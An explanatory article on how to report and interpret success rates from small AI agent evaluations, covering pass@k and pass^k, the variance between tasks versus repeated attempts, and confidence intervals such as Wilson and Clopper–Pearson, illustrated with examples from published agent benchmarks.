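# Reporting and interpreting success rates from small AI agent evaluations with repeated attempts

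## What a success rate on a small agent test consists of

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools. It runs commands, edits files or clicks through web pages, reads the results and chooses its next step, sometimes for hours. Developers, customers and government institutes test agents by giving them tasks and counting how many they complete, and they usually publish the result as a single percentage. That percentage often rests on a few dozen tasks or fewer, with a handful of attempts at each, whereas a chatbot's score on exam questions may summarise thousands of answers. Two agents with the same percentage can also have reached it in very different ways.

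### Tasks, attempts and scorers

A task is one problem in a test, together with the environment the agent works in and the rule for scoring the result. A typical programming task consists of a copy of some software with a bug, a written request to fix the bug, and a set of checks the repaired software must pass. The full set of tasks is the suite. An attempt is one run of the agent on one task from a fresh start. The scorer applies the rule at the end and may be a script, a person, or a second language model working from a checklist.

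*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls an attempt a "trial" and a scorer a "grader". Research papers also call an attempt a "run", "rollout", "episode" or "seed". The guide adds that an evaluation tests the model together with its harness, the software that passes it instructions and carries out its actions. This matters when comparing two results, because the same model in a different harness counts as a different agent.

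The scorer reduces each run to a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, which can omit important details. In one customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.5 handled a flight booking by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed by the rule as written, though Anthropic thought the customer got a better solution. Some testers give partial credit, but the resulting score can be mistaken for a success rate. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had language models steer a simulated robot through ten tasks, with ten scored episodes of each. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, but its headline score was 71.0 because partly completed episodes earned some of the points.

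### The table behind the percentage

With pass-or-fail scoring, the results fit in a table with a column for each task and a row for each attempt, which is how Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, lay them out. Here is an invented one, for an agent that made three attempts at each of three tasks:

| | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
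| Attempt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attempt 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Attempt 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A headline success rate is one summary of a table like this. There are others, and the common ones have names:

- The single-attempt success rate, or pass@1, is the probability that one attempt succeeds, averaged over tasks. The agent succeeded every time at Task A, a third of the time at Task B and never at Task C. The average is 44%, which is also the four successes divided by the nine attempts.
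- Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, averaged over tasks. With k = 3, Tasks A and B both count as solved, so pass@3 comes out at 67%.
- Pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed, averaged over tasks. Only Task A qualifies, so pass^3 comes out at 33%.

The definitions refer to probabilities, which nobody can observe, and the percentages are estimates of those probabilities from nine attempts. A tester who stopped after the first row would have estimated the single-attempt rate at 33% instead of 44%, even though the agent was the same.

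Pass@3 and pass^3 depend on how the successes are spread across tasks as well as on their number. Suppose the agent had again succeeded four times in nine, but twice at Task A and once each at B and C. The single-attempt rate would still be 44%, but pass@3 would be 100% and pass^3 would be zero.

The other two measures can be calculated from the single-attempt rate only if every task is equally hard for the agent. For an agent with a 75% chance of success on every attempt, Anthropic calculates the chance of three successes in a row as 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%. By the same reasoning, the chance of at least one success in three is about 98%. Applying this method to the 44% rate in the table above would give a pass^3 of 9%, but the observed figure is 33%. Milletarì and Kundu therefore calculate each measure task by task and then average the results.

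Real results vary just as much. In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a test of visual software engineering, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made three attempts at each task in a group called Game. Going by the published percentages, the group had 29 tasks, and the model solved 11 at the first attempt (38%), 18 at least once in three attempts (62%) and 10 every time (34%). Any of these could truthfully be reported as its success rate.

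*Bank-World* (2026), which tests agents on 25 banking tasks with eight attempts at each, has a more striking example. In one setting, a Sol model and a Grok model each failed all eight attempts on five tasks, so both have a pass@8 of 80%. But Sol succeeded all eight times on eight tasks, while Grok did so on only one, so their pass^8 figures are 32% and 4%.

The appropriate measure depends on the use. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k for agents that deal with customers, who expect the agent to work every time. Using pass@k this way assumes that someone can tell which of the k results is good, which is easy for code with automatic tests but much harder for, say, a legal memo. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute mostly reports average pass rates, but warns that these "can flatten important nuances if used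 in isolation".

### Why the tables are small

Cost is the most obvious reason agent tests are small. PaperBench asks an agent to replicate twenty machine-learning papers from scratch, and each attempt uses a GPU for 12 hours. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), running one agent through all twenty papers once costs about $9,500, including scoring, and eight attempts per paper would cost more than $75,000, since each additional attempt costs as much as the first.

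Adding tasks takes work. In *TasteVal*, a test of how well models plan machine-learning experiments, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) estimate that each task took 30 hours on average to design and build. They then recruited 24 human experts to set a standard for comparison. According to Anthropic, the team behind Bolt, a coding agent, needed three months to build its whole testing system. Running the tests takes time too. METR, a research organisation that measures how long a job AI agents can complete, runs six attempts at each task. It reports in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a full evaluation takes one to two weeks or more. In theory the roughly 1,000 runs need about a day, but the infrastructure breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check suspicious successes by hand.

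Among current suites, *TasteVal* has 8 tasks with six attempts each, the robot test has 10 tasks with ten attempts each, and *Bank-World* has 25 tasks with eight attempts each. Larger suites exist, but they can have few tasks of the kind people most want to know about. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them would take a human expert eight hours or more, so any statement about day-long work was based on those 31.

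Small suites can be reasonable. Anthropic tells developers that 20 to 50 simple tasks are a great start, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects large enough to show up in small samples. That seems right for a team comparing successive versions of its agent. A small suite is much less useful to an outsider who has a single published percentage and wants to know whether the true figure is nearer 90% or 70%.

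### Chance, and two kinds of interval

Some of the variation in reported success rates is luck, and the standard way to describe it is the binomial model. The model treats an agent's attempts at one task like tosses of the same weighted coin, so every attempt has the same probability of success and no attempt affects another. From that probability and the number of attempts, one can calculate the chance of each possible number of successes. Milletarì and Kundu give each task its own probability of success, because some tasks are harder than others for the same agent.

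People often model a whole suite as tosses of one weighted coin, with one toss per task. This further assumes either that the tasks are equally hard for the agent or that they are a random draw from a larger pool, in which case the coin's weight is the agent's average success rate over the pool. Under either assumption, an agent with a true success rate of 70% will solve nine or more of ten tasks in about 15% of tests. An agent with a true rate of 90% will solve exactly nine in only 39% of tests.

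Testers have to arrange for attempts to be independent. *ThunderSync* (2026), a paper on speeding up the training of agents, restarts both the environment and the agent's history before each attempt and passes on no solution or verdict from an earlier one. Independence is less clear in the robot test, where each model first practises a task five times and writes notes, and all ten scored episodes start from a copy of those notes. The episodes don't influence one another, but they share whatever good or bad advice the model wrote down, so a second round of practice might raise or lower all ten results together.

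Statisticians put a confidence interval around a success rate to show how far luck could have shifted it. The interval is calculated by a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions of the study, usually 95%. If a hundred teams repeated the test and each calculated its own 95% range, about 95 of the ranges should include the true rate, but no team could tell whether its own was among them.

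A credible interval is a range that contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data, a model and a prior. The prior describes how plausible each possible value was before the test. A credible interval is a more natural thing to want than a confidence interval, but somebody has to choose the prior. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) that readers commonly mistake confidence intervals for credible intervals.

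A 95% interval may contain the true value less than 95% of the time, because the calculation behind it may rely on approximations that fail for small samples. A method's coverage is how often its intervals contain the true value. Nobody can check coverage on real agents, because their true success rates are unknown, so Bowyer and colleagues used simulation. They picked a true success rate, generated artificial test results from it, calculated an interval from each set of results, and counted how many intervals contained that rate. Across 80,000 artificial data sets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions, the most familiar method's intervals contained the true rate less often than the stated level, and much less often for the smaller sets.

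### Nine tasks out of ten

In an invented example, a developer announces that its new agent solved 9 of 10 tasks in a suite of long software jobs but doesn't mention retries.

In terms of the table, there are ten columns, and someone counted nine of them as solved. The number of rows is unknown. Nine solved columns could mean nine successes in ten attempts, or nine in thirty. Before anyone calculates an interval, there are some questions to put to the developer:

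- Which tasks were they? METR looked at how a GPT-5 agent did on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent always succeeded on around a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. By choosing ten tasks from that range, a developer could arrive at almost any score without touching the agent.
- How many attempts did the agent make at each task, and what made it stop? The *ThunderSync* protocol sets three attempts in advance and rules out using the scorer's verdict to select a fourth. Trying until something works is a different procedure, even if it also happens to end after three.
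- What was the budget for each attempt, in tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), time or money? Jaffe and Sherburn stop a run after 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip or 120 hours by the clock, whichever comes first. Nine out of ten on that allowance and nine out of ten on a tenth of it are different achievements.
- Which runs did the developer leave out? Two models in *TasteVal* refused to work on one of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data. Under the *ThunderSync* rules a refusal is a failed attempt, and only a fault in the infrastructure justifies running an attempt again. There is a case for either rule, but if the agent had refused an eleventh task, the first would give 9 of 10 and the second 9 of 11.
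- What quantity does the developer claim to have measured? Statisticians call this the estimand, the exact quantity that a reported number is meant to estimate. The 90% could stand for pass@1, for pass@k with some unstated k, or for pass^k. It could also be a claim about these ten tasks only, or about long software jobs in general. Milletarì and Kundu treat those last two as separate goals, because further attempts at the same ten tasks can settle the narrower claim as precisely as anyone likes and still leave open how the agent would do on a task that nobody has tried.

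## Why more attempts cannot replace more tasks

Suppose the developer in the invented example answers the question about attempts by publishing its full table. The agent attempted each of the ten tasks ten times, succeeding every time at nine of them and never at the tenth. The developer can now advertise 90 successes in 100 attempts. That is much firmer evidence than 9 in 10 for a customer who needs exactly those ten jobs done, but the extra 90 attempts provide very little evidence about whether the agent can do a different job.

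### Two quantities behind one percentage

The two customers need to know different success rates. The fixed-suite rate is the agent's true probability of success, averaged over these ten tasks. The task-population rate is the same average over the wider class of tasks that the suite represents, such as all the long software jobs customers might bring. The natural estimate of both is 90%, but it is likely to be further off for the task-population rate.

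*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) calls the success rate on a fixed task suite "benchmark accuracy" and the success rate across the task population "generalized accuracy". NIST, the US standards agency that published the paper, plots a separate estimate of each.

The fixed-suite rate is enough for some claims, such as whether an update broke anything, whether a published score can be reproduced, or how well an agent does the same ten jobs it will run every night. But people mostly use published scores to judge how an agent will do on tasks that nobody has tried yet. They want to know whether it can handle long software jobs, or whether it is better at them than a rival. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) likewise argues that for most language model tests, the underlying ability matters more than the specific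 questions, so the error has to include the chance variation in which questions were chosen.

Reports often leave out the luck involved in which tasks were chosen. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) gives each model the same 19-question test several times and reports the standard deviation of its accuracy across runs. This is a fine measure of consistency, but an agent that always answered the same 12 questions correctly and always missed the other seven would have a standard deviation of zero, and nobody could infer from that how it would do on a twentieth question.

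### Where the error comes from

The variance of an estimate is its average squared distance from its own mean over many repetitions of the study. The square root of the variance is the standard error, and a 95% interval usually reaches about two standard errors to either side. Milletarì and Kundu derive the variance of a success rate based on M tasks with N attempts at each. The argument has four steps:

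1. Take one task at which the agent succeeds with probability p. A single attempt, scored 1 or 0, has variance p(1 − p). The average of N independent attempts has variance p(1 − p)/N.
2. Average over M tasks, and keep the same tasks in every repetition of the study. Only luck in the attempts now varies, and the variance of the overall rate is W/(MN), where W is the average of p(1 − p) across the tasks.
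3. Now draw M fresh tasks from the population for every repetition. Each task brings its own p. Write B for the variance of p across the population. Even a tester who knew every p exactly would get an average that varied from one set of tasks to the next, with variance B/M.
4. Add the two sources of variation together, with W now averaged over the population:

variance of the mean rate = B/M + W/(MN)

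The number of attempts, N, appears only in the within-task part, W/(MN), so more attempts at the same tasks shrink only that part, while adding tasks shrinks both parts.

In a small example from the same paper, the agent has a 20% chance of success at three quarters of the tasks in the population and an 80% chance at the rest, so its task-population rate is 35%. B then works out at 0.0675 and W at 0.16, which gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

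| Tasks | Attempts per task | Total attempts | Standard error, same tasks each time | Standard error, task population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 12.6 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 1.3 | 8.3 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4.0 | 4.8 |

For the task population, a thousand attempts at ten tasks are worth much less than a hundred attempts at a hundred tasks.

Milletarì and Kundu also simulate what happens when an analyst ignores this. They gave each of 20 artificial tasks a success probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and generated 20 attempts at each. The overall success rate was 48%. The correct standard error for the task population was 0.073, which gives a rough 95% range of 34–63%. Pooling the attempts, which treats all 400 as if each were at a new task, gave a standard error of 0.025 and a range of 43–53%. When they extended the table to 100 attempts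 per task, the pooled standard error kept shrinking but the correct one did not, because there were still only 20 tasks.

An analyst can estimate the standard error without knowing B or W. The simplest method is to calculate the average for each task, then divide the standard deviation of those M averages by the square root of M. The averages already include random variation between attempts, so the result accounts for both parts of the formula. In the developer's table, nine averages of 100% and one of 0% give a standard error of 10 points, whereas pooling the attempts gives 3. With ten tasks, even the 10-point estimate is imprecise, and hierarchical Bayesian models try to stabilize such estimates with a prior.

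### How many independent attempts a table is worth

How much repetition helps depends on the intraclass correlation (ICC), B/(B + W), which is the share of variation in outcomes that comes from differences between tasks. At an ICC of 0, every task is equally hard for the agent, and a second attempt at an old task is as informative as an attempt at a new one. A second attempt adds no information when the ICC is 1, because the agent always succeeds or always fails at any given task.

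Rewriting the variance formula in terms of the ICC gives the effective sample size, the number of attempts, each at a different task, that would have produced the same standard error:

effective sample size = MN / (1 + (N − 1) × ICC)

With ten tasks, ten attempts per task and an ICC of 0.6, the effective sample size is 100/6.4, or about 16. Three attempts per task would already give about 14, and a hundred would give less than 17. More attempts can never raise the effective sample size above M/ICC, where M is the number of tasks.

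How high is the ICC in practice? Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured it with 64 attempts per question on two tests: GAIA, whose questions require several steps and tools, and FRAMES, whose questions require facts from several documents. These are their figures for two models with web search:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA Level 1 (easiest) | 0.56 | 0.77 |
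| GAIA Level 2 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GAIA Level 3 (hardest) | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| FRAMES | 0.74 | 0.50 |

Six other configurations on FRAMES fell between 0.62 and 0.71. At the lowest value in the table, ten attempts at each of ten tasks give about as much information as 27 independent attempts. At the highest, they give about as much as 13. The models date from 2025 and the tasks are fairly short, so 0.6 is only a plausible working figure for a current agent on long jobs.

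A low ICC is not good evidence that an agent is inconsistent, although Mustahsan and colleagues interpret it that way. GPT-4o has the lowest ICC in the table, but it solved only 6.6% of attempts at Level 3, and an agent that nearly always fails has results that vary little, both between tasks and between attempts at the same task. The published figures imply that GPT-4o's within-task variance at Level 3 was about 0.04, compared with 0.09 for GPT-5. GPT-4o was therefore the more consistent of the two, mostly because it failed so often. The ICC is a good guide to how much another attempt at the same task would add to an evaluation, but it is a poor measure of whether an agent is dependable.

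Estimates of the ICC from few attempts also tend to be too high. For GPT-4o at Level 3, the estimate fell from 0.43 with two attempts per question to 0.30 with 64. With two attempts, task averages vary by chance alone, and the paper's formula counts that variation as a difference between tasks. A tester with three attempts per task should subtract the variation expected from chance before estimating the ICC.

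The paper also gives the pooled formula for calculating confidence intervals, although it elsewhere warns against pooling individual attempts. For GPT-4o on the 53 questions of GAIA Level 1, this formula would give an interval of about ±1.4 percentage points around the 22.7% success rate. The interval in the results is ±8.7 points, which is about what the variation between questions implies. The results table is therefore a better guide than the formula for readers who want to reuse the method.

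When the total number of attempts is fixed, it is better to spread them over more tasks. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways of dividing 400 attempts and find that 100 tasks with four attempts each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks with 40 each. They assume an ICC of about 0.83, which is higher than any they measured, but the reduction would still be 61% at an ICC of 0.3.

This comparison leaves out the cost of creating new tasks, each of which took about 30 hours to design and build in *TasteVal*. Survey statisticians face a similar choice between visiting more villages and interviewing more people in each. By their formula, the most economical number of attempts per task is the square root of (cost of a task ÷ cost of an attempt) × (1 − ICC)/ICC. If a new task costs as much as 30 attempts, the best number is between four and five attempts at an ICC of 0.6, and about eight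 at 0.3. A handful of attempts per task is therefore sensible, but forty is rarely worthwhile unless the tester has run out of tasks or wants to know how reliable the agent is at each one.

### Pooling can err in either direction

Pooling attempts makes a result look more precise than it is as an estimate for the task population, which is the usual warning. If the result is meant to describe only a fixed suite, pooling makes it look noisier than it is.

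Nguyen (2026), in *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, ran a small coding agent eight times on each of 128 tasks, in two sessions of four attempts per task. The agent failed all eight attempts on 83 tasks (65%) and succeeded in all eight on ten, so the outcome varied on only 35. It may still be able to solve some of the 83, since an agent with a one-in-ten chance at a task would fail all eight attempts 43% of the time. Still, there was little room for luck to change the total, and the agent succeeded in 103 of 512 attempts in one session and 97 in the other.

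The binomial formula gives a standard deviation of 1.75 points for the success rate over a session's 512 pooled attempts. Nguyen's estimate from the variation within tasks is 1.01 points. The binomial figure is too high because it includes all the variation in outcomes, B + W, and only W contributes when the tasks stay the same. A developer who used it to compare two versions of an agent on this suite would dismiss some real improvements as noise.

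However, the pooled standard error of 1.75 points is too low for a claim about other tasks. Nguyen's figures imply an ICC of about 0.66, and the variance formula then gives a standard error of 3.0 points for the task population. In general, when tasks differ in difficulty and each has more than one attempt, the pooled standard error is too high for a claim about the tasks tested and too low for a claim about the task population. With a single attempt per task, it is correct for the task population.

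A study of data-engineering agents shows the more familiar error. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) ran every model five times on each of 15 tasks. They calculated their intervals by task-clustered resampling. A computer draws 15 tasks at random from the original 15, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all five attempts for each task drawn and calculates the success rate of the resulting set. It does this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates.

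In a study by García-Carrasco and colleagues, one of the smaller models succeeded in 77% of its 75 attempts, with an interval from 57% to 93%. Treating the attempts as independent would have given an interval of roughly 67% to 85%. Across the study, they found that intervals calculated this way were typically about 1.5 times narrower, and they didn't use them.

A wide interval can lead to the rejection of a useful change. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*, describe a system that rewrites an agent's stored skills and accepts a revision only if it does better on a set of check tasks. They compute intervals by resampling tasks, because the attempts at one task share its goal, tools and environment. One revision raised the success rate by 6.2 points on 12 check tasks with four attempts each, but the interval ran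 from −8.3 to +22.9, so the system rejected it. The same revision later raised the success rate by 11.9 points on 86 other tasks, with an interval that excluded zero. Yu and colleagues reasonably defend the rejection, because 12 check tasks were too few to distinguish this revision from a useless one.

Sometimes even tasks are not independent of each other. Nguyen's tasks came from public software repositories, and tasks from the same repository tend to succeed and fail together. The success rate was 53% in the best repository and zero in three others. Nguyen therefore treated repositories as the independent units when testing whether a changed agent was better than the original. The changed agent succeeded in 21 more of 512 attempts, a gain of 4.1 points. For these exact tasks, that is 2.9 standard deviations of run-to-run noise, so the two agents very probably do differ on them. With the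 19 repositories as units, a gain this large would occur about 4% of the time if the change made no difference, and Nguyen had decided in advance to require 2.5% or less. Nguyen accepts both findings and does not call the change an improvement, which seems right because the aim was an agent that does better on a competition's hidden tasks.

### One environment, many attempts

The distinction is clearest in a suite with one task, where the variance for the task population is B + W/N. After a thousand attempts, W/N is negligible, and the tester knows the agent's success rate on that task to within about three percentage points. But B has not shrunk, and the tester cannot estimate it from the results, because measuring variation between tasks takes at least two tasks. Task-clustered resampling also fails, because every resample consists of the same task and the interval therefore has zero width.

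Suppose an agent always breaks into half of all company networks and never into the other half. A tester who builds one network and runs the agent against it a thousand times will report a success rate of either 0% or 100%, with a tiny margin of error, although the true rate across all networks is 50%. The effective sample size of those thousand attempts is one, and it would still be less than two if the ICC were 0.6.

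Results from a single environment can still be important, such as the UK AI Security Institute's 12 successes in 12 attempts on one simulated company network. One environment is enough to show that an agent can do something people thought it couldn't. It is also enough when that environment is the only one of interest, such as a bank's own payment system. Estimating a success rate for networks in general requires a reason from outside the test to believe that B is small. For example, other agents may each have succeeded about equally often on several different networks, or engineers may be able to show that the weakness the agent used is common.

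### Suites that nobody drew at random

The formula for the task population assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from it, but hardly any suites are built that way. García-Carrasco and colleagues took their 15 tasks from a data project they had worked on. Other testers choose tasks because a script can score them or because current models often fail them. Milletarì and Kundu call random sampling "a modeling assumption, not a guarantee of benchmark construction", and add that more attempts cannot correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks. A sceptic could say that an interval for the task population describes the uncertainty from a random draw that never took place.

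The sceptic has a point, but it is an argument against making broad claims. A tester who accepts it can report the success rate on the fixed suite, with its smaller error, and make no claim about other tasks. The argument doesn't justify using that smaller error for a claim about long software jobs in general.

Sometimes the tasks in a suite come from a real population. FRAMES contains 824 questions, and Mustahsan and colleagues drew 50 of them at random, so their intervals apply literally to the full set. More often the population is hypothetical and consists of the tasks that the same people, working in the same way, might have produced on another occasion. An interval for that population measures how much the result depends on which tasks were included in the suite. García-Carrasco and colleagues resample tasks but treat the intervals as descriptions of their own task set, not of data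 engineering as a whole.

Deliberate selection can also make these intervals too wide. If a designer always includes a few easy, a few medium and a few hard tasks, the suites will vary less than randomly drawn ones would. Taking many tasks from a few projects makes the intervals too narrow, as Nguyen's repositories show. An analyst can allow for either effect if the designer recorded how the tasks were chosen.

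No interval accounts for a suite being easier than the work it represents, and the resulting error can be much larger than the others. Nguyen tested a publicly shared coding agent once on each of 70 practice tasks from the same competition. It solved 37, or 53%, with an interval from 41% to 64%. On the competition's hidden tasks, ten public submissions of the same agent each solved between 8 and 11 of 58, or 14% to 19%. More attempts at the practice tasks would have narrowed the interval around 53% without bringing it closer to the hidden-task result. Nguyen did not test why the gap is so large, but notes that the hidden tasks need not resemble the practice ones.

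## Confidence intervals for a few tasks and for differences between agents

Suppose the ten tasks in the developer's suite were a random sample of long software jobs, and the agent made one attempt at each. The weighted-coin model then applies to its 9 successes, and statisticians have several formulas for the confidence interval. These formulas give similar intervals for hundreds of tasks, but for ten tasks the limits differ by many percentage points, and the most familiar formula gives an upper limit of 109%.

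### Three intervals for 9 of 10

Let r be the observed success rate, θ the true rate and n the number of tasks. The standard error of r is √(θ(1 − θ)/n), which nobody can calculate exactly without knowing θ. The Wald interval uses r in place of θ and assumes that the errors follow a normal curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard errors of the centre:

r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

For 9 successes in 10 tasks, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points and the interval runs from 71% to 109%. The upper limit is impossibly high because the normal curve is symmetric, whereas a score near 90% can fall much further than it can rise. Using r in place of θ is a bigger problem. After 10 successes in 10 tasks, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, even though ten tasks can't prove that the agent never fails.

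The Wilson interval keeps the normal curve but calculates the standard error from θ. It includes every true rate that lies within 1.96 of its own standard errors of the observed rate:

(r − θ)² ≤ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/n

Solving this quadratic for θ gives the two limits, with z = 1.96:

[r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 9 successes out of 10, the interval runs from 60% to 98%. If the true rate were 60%, the standard error would be about 15 points, so an agent could plausibly reach 90% by luck. At 98% it would be only about 4 points, so the interval extends much less far above 90% than below it. The centre of the interval is 79%, roughly the success rate after adding two successes and two failures to the data.

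The Clopper–Pearson interval does without the normal curve and uses binomial probabilities directly, so statisticians call it exact. Its lower limit is the true rate at which an agent would solve nine or more of ten tasks in just 2.5% of tests:

10θ⁹(1 − θ) + θ¹⁰ = 0.025, so θ = 55.5%

If an agent solves nine of ten tasks, the upper limit of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is the success rate θ at which an agent would solve nine or fewer in 2.5% of ten-task tests. The probability of solving nine or fewer is 1 − θ¹⁰, and setting this to 0.025 gives θ = 99.7%.

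| Result | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% | 55.5% to 99.7% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% | 0% to 31% |
| 90 of 100 | 84% to 96% | 83% to 94% | 82% to 95% |

The last row is for a hundred different tasks. A developer with 90 successes in 100 attempts at the same ten tasks can't use it for a claim about other tasks, because the effective sample size is much closer to ten.

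Perfect scores are common enough for the second row to matter. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported in December that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts on a simulated network of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The Wald interval for this result is again a single point, but the model's true success rate on that network could be as low as 76% by Wilson's formula, or 74% by Clopper and Pearson's.

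### How often the intervals contain the truth

Simulations by Bowyer and colleagues show how much the choice of formula matters on average. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), then repeated all of this five times. The questions were independent, with one result each. For every set, they calculated Wald, Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals, as well as bootstrap intervals from 10,000 resamples of the results.

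Wald and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate too rarely at every sample size. With 100 questions, nominal 95% Wald intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, so they missed it 1.5 times as often as they should have. For Wald intervals with ten questions, an exact calculation using the same uniform distribution of true rates gives an average coverage of about 77%. Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to the stated level even for the smallest sets.

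Coverage averaged over all possible rates hides the worst cases. An agent with a true rate of 90% will solve all ten tasks in 35% of tests. The Wald interval is then the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate, so its coverage for this agent is 65%. The formula therefore performs badly for high scores on small suites, which are also the results developers like to announce.

The bootstrap has the same weakness, since resampling ten successes always produces ten successes. For 9 successes out of 10, it gives an interval of 70% to 100%. The task-clustered intervals of García-Carrasco and colleagues rest on only 15 tasks, so they were probably still somewhat too narrow.

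Bowyer and colleagues don't give a sample size at which the Wald interval becomes safe, because that size depends on the true success rate. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals are better and no harder to use, since SciPy, a free Python library, calculates either in one line of code.

### The dispute over exact intervals

Statisticians mostly agree that the Wald interval is a poor choice for small samples, but they disagree about whether to replace it with the Wilson or the Clopper-Pearson interval.

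The exact interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Critics object that it usually does so more than 95% of the time. Ten tasks allow only eleven possible scores, so no simple rule can achieve exactly 95% coverage for every true rate, and a rule that never falls below 95% must usually be above it. For an agent with a true rate of 90%, the coverage on ten tasks is 98.7%. The higher coverage requires a wider interval, which for 9 successes in 10 tasks spans 44 percentage points, compared with 39 for Wilson's. Bowyer and colleagues consider this "overly conservative" and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. They cite a 1998 paper by Agresti and Coull whose title includes the claim "Approximate is better than 'exact'".

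Wilson's interval achieves 95% coverage only on average. For the same agent its coverage is 93%, which few people would mind. But for an agent with a true rate of 98.3% it is about 84%, because a single failure in ten tasks gives an upper limit of 98.2%, just below the true rate. That error is fairly harmless, as it makes an excellent agent look slightly worse than it is. Errors that make an agent look better than it is can do more harm. An agent with a true rate of 72% will solve all ten tasks in 3.7% of tests, and Wilson's lower limit will then be just above 72%. The exact method limits errors of this kind to 2.5% of tests, and someone approving an agent that can delete customer records may reasonably insist on using it.

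Wilson's interval suits a table of many agents, or a developer tracking progress, where nobody acts on any one interval and unnecessary width obscures real differences. The exact interval is better when one result decides whether to release an agent or sign a contract and false assurance would be harmful. A tester concerned only about overestimating the success rate can put the whole 5% risk on the lower side, which makes the exact lower bound for 9 successes out of 10 equal to 61%.

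The guarantee covers only chance variation in independent results, not bias from a developer retrying failed tasks or choosing easy ones. In the invented 9 of 10 example, not knowing whether the developer retried tasks matters more than whether the lower limit is 55.5% or 60%.

### Overlapping intervals are a poor test of a difference

Two agents can really differ even when their intervals overlap, so people are being too strict when they conclude from an overlap, as they often do, that there is no real difference. Luck would have to push one agent to the bottom of its range and the other to the top at the same time, which is much less likely than either alone.

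When two independent results have the same standard error, the standard error of their difference is √2 times as large. The difference is therefore significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 × √2, or about 2.8, times the standard error of either result. The two 95% intervals overlap until the difference reaches about 3.9 times that standard error, so agents can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. For example, if one agent solves 2 of 10 tasks and another solves 8 of 10, their Wilson intervals are 6–51% and 49–94%. These overlap slightly, but a proper test finds the difference significant.

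Fisher's exact test is the standard test for comparing two small, independent sets of results. Its p-value is the probability, given the total number of successes, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed if the agents were equally good. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. If one agent succeeds 2 times out of 10 and the other 8 times out of 10, p is 0.023.

Like the Clopper–Pearson interval, Fisher's test is conservative. If two agents both had true success rates of 50% and made ten attempts each, the test would show a significant difference in only 1.3% of comparisons, not 5%. Bowyer and colleagues found the corresponding intervals too wide, especially for small samples. Wald intervals for the difference were too narrow, and replacing the normal distribution with the t-distribution, a common remedy for small samples, produced intervals more than 100 percentage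 points wide.

### From three successes to six

AISI's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, show that ten attempts reveal little about a moderate difference in success rates. "The Last Ones" is a simulated attack on a company network, divided into 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole simulation in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. A newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. A news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, says the earlier version "had managed just 3 of 10", which could lead readers to conclude that the success rate doubled.

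Together, the two checkpoints succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, each of the 167,960 ways of distributing the nine successes among the 20 attempts would be equally likely. The first checkpoint has three or fewer successes in 31,060 of them, and the newer one has three or fewer in another 31,060. The two-sided p-value is therefore 62,120/167,960, or about 0.37. A simple normal approximation, which is less cautious, gives 0.18.

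The newer checkpoint would have needed 9 successes for a significant result. An interval for the difference, built from the two Wilson intervals, runs from −12 to +60 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both a doubling of the success rate and no change.

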